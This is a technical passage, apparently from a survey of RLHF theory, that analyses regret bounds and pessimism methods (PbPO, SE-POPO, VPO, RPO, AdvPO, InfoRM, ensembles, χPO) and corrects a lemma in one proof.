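The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates the two. With $\Sigma_k=\lambda I+\sum_{s<k}z_sz_s^\top$, the matrix of past comparisons that the enhancer uses, and $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top Mv}$,

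$$(\theta^\star-\theta_k)^\top u_k\ \le\ \|\theta^\star-\theta_k\|_{\Sigma_k}\;\|u_k\|_{\Sigma_k^{-1}} .$$

The first factor measures how wrong $\theta_k$ is about the pairs that labellers have already compared. The second measures how poorly those pairs cover the best policy. If every past comparison had tested the direction $u_k$, the second factor would be small, and even a fairly wrong $\theta_k$ could add little regret.

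The confidence set bounds the first factor. By the same steps as in the coverage guarantee of Zhan and colleagues, the sum of squared errors over the compared pairs is of order $\kappa^2d\log(Bk/\delta)$, so the first factor is of order $\kappa\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. The $\kappa$ again comes from converting errors in preference probability into errors in reward gaps.

We can't compute the second factor because it depends on the unknown $\pi^\star$. But the enhancer maximises the same quantity over all policies, so its uncertainty $w_k$ is at least $\|u_k\|_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$.

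It remains to show that the enhancer runs out of uncertain things to test, which is the job of the elliptical potential lemma. Suppose that a comparison with feature difference $x$ changes the matrix $V$ to $V+xx^\top$, and let $w^2=x^\top V^{-1}x$. The determinant then grows by a known factor:

$$\det(V+xx^\top)=\det(V)\,(1+w^2).$$

Every uncertain comparison therefore raises $\log\det V$ noticeably, by at least $w^2/2$ if $w^2\le1$. But the determinant cannot grow quickly for long. Each feature difference has length at most 2, so after $K$ comparisons $\log\det V$ has risen by at most $d\log(1+4K/(d\lambda))$. Adding up the rounds gives

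$$\sum_{k=1}^K\min(1,w_k^2)\ \le\ 2d\log\!\Big(1+\frac{4K}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

In the simplest case, each comparison tests a single feature, and the two options differ by 1 in that feature alone. A feature already tested $n$ times has squared uncertainty $1/(\lambda+n)$, and the sum of these terms over $n$ grows only logarithmically. With $d$ features, the total is about $d$ times a logarithm.

Finally, applying Cauchy-Schwarz over rounds gives $\sum_k w_k\le\sqrt{K\sum_k w_k^2}$, which is of order $\sqrt{dK}$. Multiplying this by the parameter error, which is of order $\kappa\sqrt d$, gives a regret bound of order $\kappa d\sqrt K$.

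Jia's version handles two details more carefully. First, the lemma concerns average feature differences, while the enhancer uses the pairs actually drawn. Relating the two introduces a factor of 5 in the squared uncertainty and requires a regularisation constant $\lambda$ of order $d\log(K/\delta)$. Second, Jia treats rounds with $w_k>1$ separately, and the lemma also limits how many of them there can be.

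### A missing condition in the appendix

One step of the written proof is wrong. In bounding the parameter error, Jia claims that the sum of squared errors is at most of order $\kappa^2d\log(Bk/\delta)$ for every $\theta$ of length at most $B$, whether or not it fits the data. The claim fails, for example, when the true reward gap in every compared pair is 1 and a candidate reward model puts every gap at 0. Each comparison then adds 1 to the sum, so it reaches $k$ after $k$ comparisons, while the claimed limit grows only as $\log k$.

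The mistake comes from Lemma 3 in the appendix, which is stated for every reward model in the class. The last lines of its proof replace a reward model's loss of fit with the radius $\zeta_k$, but this is valid only if the reward model is in the confidence set.

The repair is short. For all reward models in the class at once, the lemma's argument does establish

$$\sum_{s\le k}\mathbb E\big[\big((\theta^\star-\theta)^\top z_s\big)^2\big]\ \le\ \kappa^2\Big(\ell_k(\theta^\star)-\ell_k(\theta)+c\log\frac{N_k}{\delta}\Big),$$

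where $\ell_k$ is the log-likelihood, $N_k$ is the number of representatives needed to cover the class, and the expectation is over the drawing of each pair and its label. A $\theta$ that fits badly makes the right side large, as it should. For a $\theta$ in the confidence set, the difference in log-likelihood is at most $\zeta_k$, and the limit that Jia needs follows. The regret proof applies it only to $\theta_k$, which is the least favourable member of the set and so belongs to it by definition. The theorem survives.

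The repaired version also shows how the radius affects the regret bound. The parameter error grows as $\sqrt{\zeta_k}$, so a radius a hundred times larger can raise the bound tenfold. The inequality that Jia states for every $\theta$ omits the radius, so a larger confidence set appears not to weaken the bound.

### A shorter argument with a smaller factor

For linear rewards, the outer ellipsoid from the comparison of confidence sets bounds the parameter error more directly. Every $\theta$ in the likelihood set satisfies

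$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Big[\sum_{s\le k}z_sz_s^\top\Big](\theta-\hat\theta)\ \le\ 2\kappa\zeta_k ,$$

even if the best fit $\hat\theta$ is on the boundary of the class, because the log-likelihood is concave and the class is convex. The true parameters satisfy the same inequality, so the distance between them and $\theta_k$, on the scale set by the compared pairs, is at most $\sqrt{8\kappa\zeta_k}$. The potential lemma applies to the sampled pairs, whose squared uncertainty is on average at least $w_k^2$, and a standard concentration inequality covers the difference between samples and averages. The regret is then of order

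$$d\sqrt{\kappa K},$$

with $\sqrt\kappa$ in place of $\kappa$.

Jia's proof loses the other $\sqrt\kappa$ because it treats an error of one percentage point in a preference probability as equally hard to detect at every probability, when it is much easier to detect near 0 or 1. A response that wins 2% of its comparisons rather than 1% has twice as many wins, whereas the difference between 50% and 51% is hard to detect.

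The gain is larger for token-level rewards. The features of all $H$ tokens together can have length $\sqrt H$, and the lemma that relates sampled pairs to averages needs a $\lambda$ proportional to the square of that length, $H$. Jia's $\lambda$ lacks this factor, and including it would raise one term of the bound to $BdH^2\sqrt K$. The shorter argument doesn't use the lemma and gives a bound of $dH\sqrt{\kappa K}$ as long as $B^2H$ is at most $\kappa d$. This bound matches the lower bound's dependence on response length.

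### Which policy is good?

Jia's Corollary 1 uses the regret bound to work out how many comparisons are enough to reach a given loss. If $K$ is at least of order $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$, the average loss is at most $\epsilon$, so the loss is at most $\epsilon$ in at least one round. The corollary doesn't identify that round, and developers can't find it by checking the losses, because the losses depend on the unknown true reward.

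Chen and colleagues note in their monograph on the statistics of reinforcement learning that, under suitable conditions, regret guarantees convert into guarantees on the number of samples needed. A common conversion picks one of the $K$ policies at random, so its expected loss equals the average loss over all $K$.

If the true reward stays in the set and the optimisation is exact, no round of PbPO makes the policy worse. The last policy's loss is then at most the average, so a developer can release that policy, which is a better answer than the corollary gives. In practice, a gradient-based approximation can make a policy worse, so comparing several saved policies on fresh labels is safer.

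The regret also leaves out the enhancer's responses, and no bound of order $\sqrt K$ could include them. If their reward is on average 0.5 below that of the best response, the total shortfall is 5,000 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The bound with a language model's numbers

Jia's reward model for LLaMA 2 has $d=4{,}096$ features. Take $B=1$, so that no reward gap exceeds 2. At a gap of 2 the better response wins 88% of the time, and

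$$\kappa=\frac{1}{0.88\times0.12}\approx9.5 .$$

If we drop constants and logarithms, the bound on the average loss is $\kappa d/\sqrt K$, or about $39{,}000/\sqrt K$. No policy can lose more than 2 per round, so the bound is uninformative until $K$ reaches about $4\times10^8$ comparisons. Jia's main experiments used 9,600 comparisons, for which the bound is about 400, or 200 times the largest possible loss.

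The first figure understates the requirement because it leaves out the logarithms. Including them, with $\delta=0.05$ and the unspecified constants set to 1, raises the requirement to about $4\times10^{12}$ comparisons. The shorter argument lowers the first figure to 40 million, again without constants and logarithms.

Jia's guessing problem is hard for every algorithm, so a looser-than-necessary proof is only part of the explanation. The lower bound as stated requires at least $d^2/4$ comparisons, about 4.2 million, and at that number no algorithm can guarantee an average loss below 0.5. The same calculation works for fewer comparisons if the weights are as large as $B$ allows. With 9,600 comparisons, every algorithm then has an average loss of at least 0.98 on some problem in the class, while guessing all the signs at random has an average loss of 1. So 9,600 comparisons, about 2.3 for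 each of the 4,096 features, are almost no help in learning the hardest linear reward.

Any improvement that PbPO achieves with so few labels must therefore come from structure that the theorem does not use. For example, the responses a language model produces may differ in far fewer than 4,096 directions. The potential lemma's bound before the last simplification, $2\log(\det V_K/\det V_0)$, would be smaller in that case, and developers could compute it from the collected comparisons. If the feature differences lay in 50 directions and the radius shrank accordingly, the bound would become informative at about 57,000 comparisons, or 6,000 with the shorter argument, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Jia doesn't report the determinant, so it is unknown how many directions matter in the experiments.

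The supervised model also provides structure. A fine-tuned language model already gives reasonable answers, whereas the starting policy in the guessing problem contains no information about which responses are good.

### Why $\kappa$ grows exponentially

If reward gaps can reach $R$, then

$$\kappa=2+e^{R}+e^{-R}.$$

The table shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Its last two columns give the number of comparisons at which each bound falls below the largest possible loss, again with $d=4{,}096$ and ignoring constants and logarithms.

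| Largest reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | κ | Comparisons, Jia's bound | Comparisons, shorter argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁷ |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁹ |

Large reward gaps are not unusual. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give the example of a question with a single correct answer. Labellers nearly always agree on such a question, and under the Bradley-Terry model that means a large reward gap.

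The difficulty arises when labellers compare good responses only with a much worse one. Suppose two good responses have rewards 10 and 9 higher than a poor one. The poor response beats the first about once in 22,000 comparisons and the second about once in 8,100, so finding out which good response is better would take tens of thousands of labels. If labellers compared the two good responses directly, the better one would win 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels would usually be enough.

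So the exponential factor depends on which responses labellers compare. Xie and colleagues, who introduced XPO, had left open whether any efficient online method could avoid it. Chen and colleagues say that Xie's group conjectured it might be unavoidable.

### Comparing good responses with good responses

Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, splits training into intervals. Within each interval, one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed policy called the sampler. At the end of the interval, the trained policy becomes the next sampler, so the sampler gets stronger during training.

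SE-POPO also favours reward models under which the current policy would often beat the sampler, whereas VPO favours those under which some policy could earn a high reward. The probability of winning can't exceed 1, however large the rewards are. The bonus is again added to the DPO loss, so SE-POPO needs no separate reward model.

The proof first bounds the regret in terms of win rates against the sampler and then converts it into rewards. Let $y^\star$ be the best response, $y$ the current policy's response and $y'$ the sampler's. If $y$ is at most 1 better than $y'$, then

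$$r^*(y^\star)-r^*(y)\ \le\ 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^\star\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. The condition excludes exactly the case in which both responses beat the sampler almost every time. If $y$ is much worse than $y'$, the win rates differ a lot, because the best response beats $y'$ at least half the time. If $y$ is close to $y'$, the logistic function is steep enough to show the difference.

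When the reward of $y$ exceeds that of the sampler's response by more than 1, the inequality does not apply, but the policy has made progress and the next sampler will be better. Since the rewards have a range of $R_{\max}$, this can happen only about $R_{\max}$ times. Chen and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons needed is polynomial in the reward range, and they present SE-POPO as the first online method with this property.

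For a range of 10, the conversion factor $20R_{\max}$ is 200, compared with a $\kappa$ of 22,000. For a range of 2, the factor is 40 and $\kappa$ is only 9.5. On this step alone, the new analysis is better only for ranges above about 4.5.

### Lower bounds for optimistic methods

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that some exponential factors in the regret bounds reflect real failures of the algorithms. In one example, there is no prompt and the three responses have true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and VPO's calibration policy gives the best response more than half its probability. Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest reward the method allows. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is at least 3, then for any choice of optimism strength, VPO's KL-regularised loss stays at or above 0.5 until round $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$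 with probability at least 16%. For $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

VPO fails here because it measures uncertainty against one policy and collects comparisons from another. The two poor responses have uncertain rewards relative to the response the calibration policy favours, so VPO gives them preference. But it draws both responses in a pair from its current policy, so labellers compare the poor responses with each other, which gives no information about how they compare with the best one. PbPO avoids this mismatch because the enhancer maximises uncertainty relative to the baseline, and labellers compare the enhancer's response with the baseline's.

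Li and Yan use a second example to show that VPO can still fail when it is changed to draw one response from the reference policy. In this example, the reference policy almost always gives the worst response, and the two good ones differ in reward by 2. Both beat the reference response nearly every time, so the labels do not reveal which of the two is better. With probability at least 1/64, the loss remains at least 0.01 for a number of rounds that can grow as $e^{r_{\max}}$.

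Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and it calibrates its optimism against the current policy in every round. Without a KL penalty, its regret over $T$ rounds is of order

$$\big(A^{3/2}r_{\max}^{3/2}+A^2r_{\max}\big)\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithms, where $A$ is the number of possible responses. With a KL penalty, the regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, so the exponent is 0.505 for $\beta=0.02$ and 0.67 for $\beta=1$. Neither bound has an exponential factor. But the proof covers only a single prompt with $A$ unrelated responses, and a bound that grows with $A^2$ is of no use when the responses are all possible texts.

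The exponential of $r_{\max}/\beta$ in the first example comes from the KL-regularised policy, not from the slope of the logistic function. Greedy methods have a similar factor. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension from the greedy bound of Wu and colleagues but keeps a factor of $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, which is about 5 billion for $\beta=0.1$. PbPO's theoretical objective has no KL penalty, so only $\kappa$ matters for its bound.

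It is unclear whether PbPO needs $\kappa$ or even $\sqrt\kappa$. Its moving baseline resembles the samplers of SE-POPO and of Li and Yan's algorithm, but its enhancer may pick a response far worse than the baseline's, which makes the label almost certain in advance. At a reward gap of 10, the label gives about 5,500 times less information about the size of the gap than a label on two evenly matched responses. The matrix $\Sigma_k$ gives both comparisons full weight, so the enhancer then favours other directions as if this one had been properly tested. Weighting each comparison by the slope of the logistic function at its estimated gap would correct this, though the estimate may be poor early in training.

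## How is the worst case computed for a language model?

The guarantees for worst-case training assume that an algorithm can find the least favourable reward model in the confidence set, and then the policy that does best against it. No known method does this exactly for a language model. Practical methods replace part of the problem with an easier one and lose part of the guarantee.

Checking whether a reward model belongs to the confidence set requires comparing its log-likelihood with the highest in the class, but gradient training of a neural network cannot guarantee that it has found the highest. The set may also have an irregular shape, so a search for its least favourable member can get stuck at a poor answer, and training has to repeat the search after every policy update. Jia calls the problem generally intractable for neural networks.

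Jia makes the problem much easier by freezing all of the reward model except its last, linear layer. The log-likelihood is then concave in that layer's weights $\theta$, so the confidence set is convex. The inner problem depends on the policy only through $u$, the policy's average feature vector minus the baseline's. Finding the worst reward means minimising $\theta^\top u$ over the confidence set, which standard optimisers can do. Optimising the policy is still hard, because training has to estimate $u$ from sampled text and the gain is not concave in the language model's weights.

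### A penalty in place of the set

Jia's practical version of PbPO drops the hard limit on fit and charges for poor fit instead. This is a Lagrangian relaxation. For a given policy, the reward model becomes

$$r^\pi=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\ \big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_b)-w\,\ell(r)\big],$$

where $\ell(r)$ is the log-likelihood of all the comparisons so far and $w$ is the likelihood weight. A large $w$ keeps $r^\pi$ close to the maximum-likelihood reward. With $w=0$ the labels have no influence at all, and the reward model simply marks down whatever the policy does more often than the baseline.

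Jia describes the result as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and maximises its gain over the baseline under $r^\pi$. In each round, the algorithm trains the enhancer and collects a batch of comparisons labelled by GPT-4. It then alternates between one gradient step on the policy, to raise its reward under the current reward model, and several on the reward model, to lower the bracketed expression.

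In the A, B, C example with B as the baseline, the penalised problem can be solved exactly. For any $w$ between 0.05 and 2, the policy answers C with probability $w/2$ and otherwise answers A. At $w=0.112$ it answers C with probability 5.6%, which is the same policy that the confidence set with radius 1.92 gave. At $w=2$ it always answers C, as the greedy method does.

When $w$ is below 0.05, the penalty and the confidence set give different policies. A radius above 8.4 made the policy answer B every time, but with $w=0.02$ the penalised policy still moves 40% of its probability away from B. Close to the baseline, the gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the penalty for uncertainty grows with its square, so a small move in a direction that the fitted reward favours is always worthwhile. PbPO can therefore keep training where the theorem's very large radius would have stopped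 it.

A quadratic approximation shows which radius a given weight corresponds to. Let $H$ be the curvature of the log-likelihood at the best fit. The penalised reward model has parameters $\hat\theta-H^{-1}u/w$, and its log-likelihood falls short of the maximum by

$$\zeta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{u^\top H^{-1}u}{2w^2}.$$

The effective radius is therefore small if the comparisons have tested the policy's difference from the baseline well, and large if the policy departs in an untested direction. Jia tried weights up to 0.1. Suppose all 9,600 comparisons were between evenly matched responses and tested exactly the direction the policy had moved. At $w=0.1$, the effective radius would be about 0.02, making training practically greedy. If only one comparison in a hundred tested that direction, the radius would be about 2.

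The alternating updates also solve a slightly different problem from the game. In the same approximation, a leader who allows for the follower's response maximises $\hat\theta^\top u-u^\top H^{-1}u/w$. But each policy step in the algorithm treats the current reward model as fixed. If that model is already the best response to the current policy, the step follows the gradient of $\hat\theta^\top u-u^\top H^{-1}u/(2w)$, which has half the penalty. This is the same penalty the leader would face with twice the likelihood weight.

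The steps also have to be small. At $w=0.112$, if the policy always answers A, the matching reward model rates C above A by 0.69, so the best response is to always answer C. Once the policy does so, two recorded wins at this weight are not enough to stop the penalised fit from lowering C as far as the class permits, and the best response is A again. If each side fully optimised against the other, the policy would alternate between A and C forever. With small steps, it can settle near the 5.6% mixture, but Jia gives no convergence proof for a language model.

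### How much of the guarantee survives the penalty

Jia's regret theorem covers only the version that uses the exact set, but most of the argument carries over if we assume exact optimisation in each round.

Write $P(\pi)$ for the smallest value of $G_r(\pi)+w[\ell_{\max}-\ell(r)]$ over all reward models, where $G_r(\pi)$ is again the gain over the baseline, and let $\Delta$ be the true reward's own loss of fit, $\ell_{\max}-\ell(r^*)$. The true reward is one of the candidates in the minimum, so the chosen policy's true gain is at least $P(\hat\pi)-w\Delta$. Since $\hat\pi$ maximises $P$, its loss against any competitor satisfies

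$$V_*(\pi)-V_*(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \big[G_*(\pi)-P(\pi)\big]+w\Delta .$$

This is the three-line argument with one more term. The true reward no longer has to lie inside any set, but a round can now make the policy worse than its baseline by up to $w\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true reward's misfit. In large samples $\Delta$ averages half the number of parameters, or about 2,000 for Jia's 4,096 features. At $w=0.1$ that allows a loss of 200 in a single round, so the argument does not guarantee steady improvement in any useful sense at this scale.

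Combining the inequality with the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ of Zhan and colleagues gives, for $n$ independent comparisons, a bound of the form

$$\frac{C(\pi)^2\kappa^2}{4wn}+w\,s,$$

where $s$ is of order $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)$, the size of the reward class on a log scale. The best weight is $C(\pi)\kappa/(2\sqrt{sn})$, and it recovers the confidence set's rate, which is proportional to $C(\pi)$. But nobody knows $C(\pi)$ in advance. If we set the weight as though it were 1, the bound becomes proportional to $C(\pi)^2+1$. The penalty therefore costs little against well-covered competitors and a lot against poorly covered ones.

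The same calculation, summed over PbPO's rounds, again gives a regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt K$ when $w$ is about $\kappa/\sqrt K$. With $\kappa=9.5$ and 9,600 comparisons, $w$ is about 0.1, which is within the range Jia tested. The agreement may be a coincidence, since 9.5 came from an arbitrary limit on the size of the rewards. The bound is also as uninformative at this scale as the original.

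### Folding the reward model into the policy

Liu and colleagues begin with nearly the same penalised objective for a fixed set of $n$ comparisons, and add a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r}\ \big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_b)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-w\,\ell(r)\big].$$

They weight the gain by $\eta$ instead of weighting the likelihood by $w$, and they average the log-likelihood over the $n$ comparisons, so $w=1/(\eta n)$. Apart from the KL term, the difference from PbPO is that they keep the baseline and data fixed, whereas PbPO updates both in every round.

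The KL term makes it possible to eliminate the reward model in a few steps:

1. Swap the order, so that the minimum over reward models comes first and the maximum over policies is on the inside.
2. For a fixed reward model, the best policy is the familiar exponential formula $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and the highest penalised value is the average of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. What remains is

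$$\min_r\ \Big[\mathbb E_x\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)\big]-V_r(\pi_b)-w\,\ell(r)\Big].$$

3. Write the reward in terms of its own best policy, as in DPO: $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. The normalising terms cancel, both in the likelihood and between the first two terms above.
4. Drop the part that does not depend on $\pi_r$ and divide by $wn$.

The result is a loss on the policy alone:

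$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)\;+\;\eta\beta\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_b}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is an ordinary supervised training loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). It needs no reward model, no inner loop and no sampling from the policy during training. The offline version of VPO has the same loss, with the calibration policy as the baseline.

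In the three-response example from the start, where $a$ has beaten $b$ once and $c$ is untested, always answering $a$ and splitting evenly between $a$ and $c$ have the same DPO loss. With the preferred response as the baseline, RPO adds $-\eta\beta\log\pi(a)$ to the loss. This term is zero for always answering $a$ and $\eta\beta\log 2$ for the even split, so always answering $a$ is the only optimum, however small $\eta$ is. If the baseline were the reference policy instead, the supervised term would train the policy to imitate it. Then $c$ would keep exactly its starting probability of 10%, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of $\pi(b)$ to $\pi(a)$.

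The supervised term also changes the gradient step. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but both probabilities can fall in the process. Liu and colleagues point out that changing $\beta$ only rescales DPO's step for each example, while $\eta$ turns the step towards the baseline's responses.

The RPO experiments use $\eta=0.005$, and one of the two training sets has about 60,000 prompts. With one comparison per prompt, these values correspond to a likelihood weight of 0.0033 in PbPO, about a twelfth of 0.04, the smaller of the two weights that worked best for Jia. By this measure, RPO is the more cautious method, but it also has more data, which calls for a lower weight.

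### When the swap is valid

The maximum and the minimum cannot always be exchanged. To exchange them, Liu and colleagues require the class of reward models to be compact and the objective to be "convex-like" on it. Convex-like means that for any two reward models and any weighting of them, the class contains a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs, whatever the policy. Linear rewards satisfy this condition because averages of linear rewards are linear. The rewards that a language model of fixed size can represent probably do not, because a third network of that size cannot in general express the average of two networks' log-probabilities.

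The KL term is also needed, because without it the two orders can have the same value but lead to different policies. In the A, B, C example, every mixture of A and C is a best response to the least favourable reward model, including always choosing C, but only the mixture that chooses C 5.6% of the time solves the original problem. With a KL penalty, each reward model has a single best policy, and Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy for the least favourable reward model solves the problem in both orders.

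If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the true reward is in the class, their bound on the loss against any competitor is

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R})^2\,\big(C(\pi)^2+1\big)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt n$, and $\eta$ also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The factor $C(\pi)^2+1$ is the price of the penalty derived above. For a different set of prompts, the bound grows by the largest ratio between a prompt's new frequency and its frequency in training.

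Of these methods, this one has the best theoretical backing in a form close to what developers run, because the theorem and the code use the same loss. The figures are no better than before. With $R=2$, $C(\pi)=1$ and $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)\approx4{,}096$, the first term falls below 2, the largest possible loss, only after about 7.6 million comparisons. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

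### A formula for the worst case

If the confidence set is an ellipsoid, the inner problem needs neither a game nor a swap. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* uses an ellipsoid over the weights of the reward model's last layer and treats everything below that layer as fixed. Let $e(x,y)$ be the features that enter the last layer, $\hat\theta$ the fitted weights, and $g$ the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference responses, which act as the baseline. AdvPO solves

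$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_M\le b}\ \theta^\top g-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner minimum is $\hat\theta^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$. The weights that attain it are

$$\theta_{\text{worst}}=\hat\theta-\frac{b}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}\,M^{-1}g .$$

PPO can then run as usual with $\theta_{\text{worst}}$ in place of $\hat\theta$, as long as training recomputes $g$ as the policy changes. Responses that move the policy's average further in a poorly tested direction lose reward, and responses that move it back gain some. With 4,096 features, $M^{-1}$ has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter network, and it can be computed once before training.

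The formula applies to the policy's average, not to single responses, so it matters how well training estimates $g$. Estimating $g$ from one response at a time would turn the penalty into the more conservative response-by-response version, and a small batch gives a penalty between the two.

The confidence set itself is on weaker ground. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves a constant error that does not shrink with more data. A more serious problem lies in the matrix,

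$$M=\lambda I+\sum_i\big[e(x_i,y_w)e(x_i,y_w)^\top+e(x_i,y_l)e(x_i,y_l)^\top\big],$$

which adds up the features of single responses, whereas a comparison gives information only about their difference. The proof relies on a result for regression models in which each response would count as an observation of its own.

Suppose that, in Zhu and colleagues' example with P, Q, S and T, the data contain 100 comparisons of P with Q and one of Q with S, and only the comparison of Q with S tests the first feature. The uncertainty about that feature's weight is 1 when computed from a matrix of feature differences (with $b=1$ and $\lambda=0$), but 0.1 when computed from AdvPO's matrix, because P and Q appear so often in the data. More comparisons of P with Q would lower AdvPO's figure further without adding any information about that weight. With $b$ fixed, AdvPO would eventually rely on the same mistaken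 weight as the greedy method.

Summing $zz^\top$ over the feature differences $z$ would fix this and recover the ellipsoid of Zhu and colleagues. The two matrices agree on average if the features of the compared responses are uncorrelated and have mean zero. This condition is doubtful for an ordinary reward model, because two answers to the same prompt probably have much in common.

In the AdvPO experiments, $b^2$ is chosen from 1, 5, 10 and 15 to keep the uncertainty stable late in training and give a high learned reward on validation prompts, rather than being derived from a confidence level. For evenly matched pairs, $b^2$ is about eight times the likelihood radius, so 15 corresponds to a radius of 1.9, the conventional value for a single unknown gap. A joint 95% set for 4,096 weights would need a radius of about 2,100. The penalised rewards are also rescaled before PPO uses them, a step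 that is not part of the derivation.

### From an ellipsoid to a distance

Miao and colleagues arrive at a similar penalty from the opposite direction. Their reward model, InfoRM, squeezes each response through an information bottleneck, a narrow layer trained to keep what predicts the preference and discard the rest. They noticed that the responses GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking lay far from the supervised model's responses in this compressed space. So they subtract from each response's reward a multiple of

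$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $h$ is the response's compressed representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the supervised model's responses. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where ordinary responses vary little.

They then show that the penalty matches a worst case over an ellipsoid. If the reward is linear in $h$, and the compared responses are independent samples from the supervised model whose features have mean zero, then the matrix of feature differences is about twice the matrix of the supervised model's features. The lowest plausible reward of a response is then its fitted reward minus a multiple of its features' distance from zero. The mean-zero assumption is more reasonable here than for AdvPO, because training pulls InfoRM's representations towards a normal distribution centred on zero.

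Miao and colleagues call the two objectives equivalent, but their derivation mistakenly moves the minimum inside the average, which gives the more cautious response-by-response penalty. They also add $\mu$ after the derivation. This is harmless, because subtracting a baseline with average features $\mu$ before taking the minimum would have produced the same term.

Other assumptions do not hold in the experiments. InfoRM computes its reward from $h$ with a small nonlinear network. The comparisons come from Anthropic's public preference data, while the supervised models were trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, so the compared responses are not samples from those models. The distance then measures how unusual a response is for the starting model, which is weak evidence of whether labellers have compared similar responses. An unusually good response also gets the same penalty as an equally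 unusual bad one.

The penalty takes little computation, because the compressed space has between 64 and 256 dimensions and the number of operations needed to compute the distance scales with the square of the number of dimensions.

### Several reward models as a rough set

Ensembles are the most direct way to imitate a confidence set. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random seeds and treat them as samples of the reward functions the data allow. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* studied two ways of using them to score each response separately. One takes the lowest score from any member, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance of the scores from their mean.

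The members are not chosen to be unfavourable to the policy, and nothing ensures that they cover the true reward. Suppose, generously, that the true reward of a response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the members' scores. With $K$ members, it is below all of them with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is 25% for three members and 17% for five. Reducing this to 5% takes 19 members. These probabilities apply to a response picked in advance, but training searches for responses that every member scores highly, including those where all the members make the same mistake.

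Ensemble members are likely to share mistakes because they learn from the same labels. In the extreme case, each member is a linear layer on the same frozen network. With a little regularisation, the fit has a single optimum, so every seed leads to the same weights and the members never disagree, even about responses no labeller has seen. Members of a real ensemble disagree because the layers below the last one trained differently, and this disagreement is not necessarily large where comparisons are scarce.

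Memory and computation grow with the number of members, since each must score every sampled response. Using small trained adapters on a shared network (LoRA) reduces the memory, but each response still needs several evaluations. An alternative is to compute an interval for each response from a single reward model, $\hat\theta^\top e\pm b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e}$, and train on the interval's lower end. This uses AdvPO's ellipsoid without averaging over responses, and it has the same problem with $M$.

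### Changing the regulariser

The penalty on distance from the reference policy can also provide pessimism, without a set of reward models. Huang and colleagues propose this in χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) to remedy the KL penalty's weakness on fixed data.

To see how it works, let $\rho(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and suppose that both responses in each comparison came from the reference policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error of the fitted reward gap on such pairs. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the error in a policy's gain over the reference policy is at most

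$$\varepsilon\sqrt{D(\pi)}\ \le\ \frac{\tau}{2}D(\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\tau},\qquad D(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\rho(y)^2\big],$$

for any $\tau>0$. The quantity $D(\pi)$ is one plus the χ² divergence. Subtracting $\tfrac{\tau}{2}D(\pi)$ from the fitted value therefore covers the possible error for every policy at once, up to a constant. The policy that maximises the penalised value loses at most $\tau D(\pi)+\varepsilon^2/\tau$ against any competitor $\pi$, or $2\varepsilon\sqrt{D(\pi)}$ with the best choice of $\tau$. As with a confidence set, only the competitor's coverage matters.

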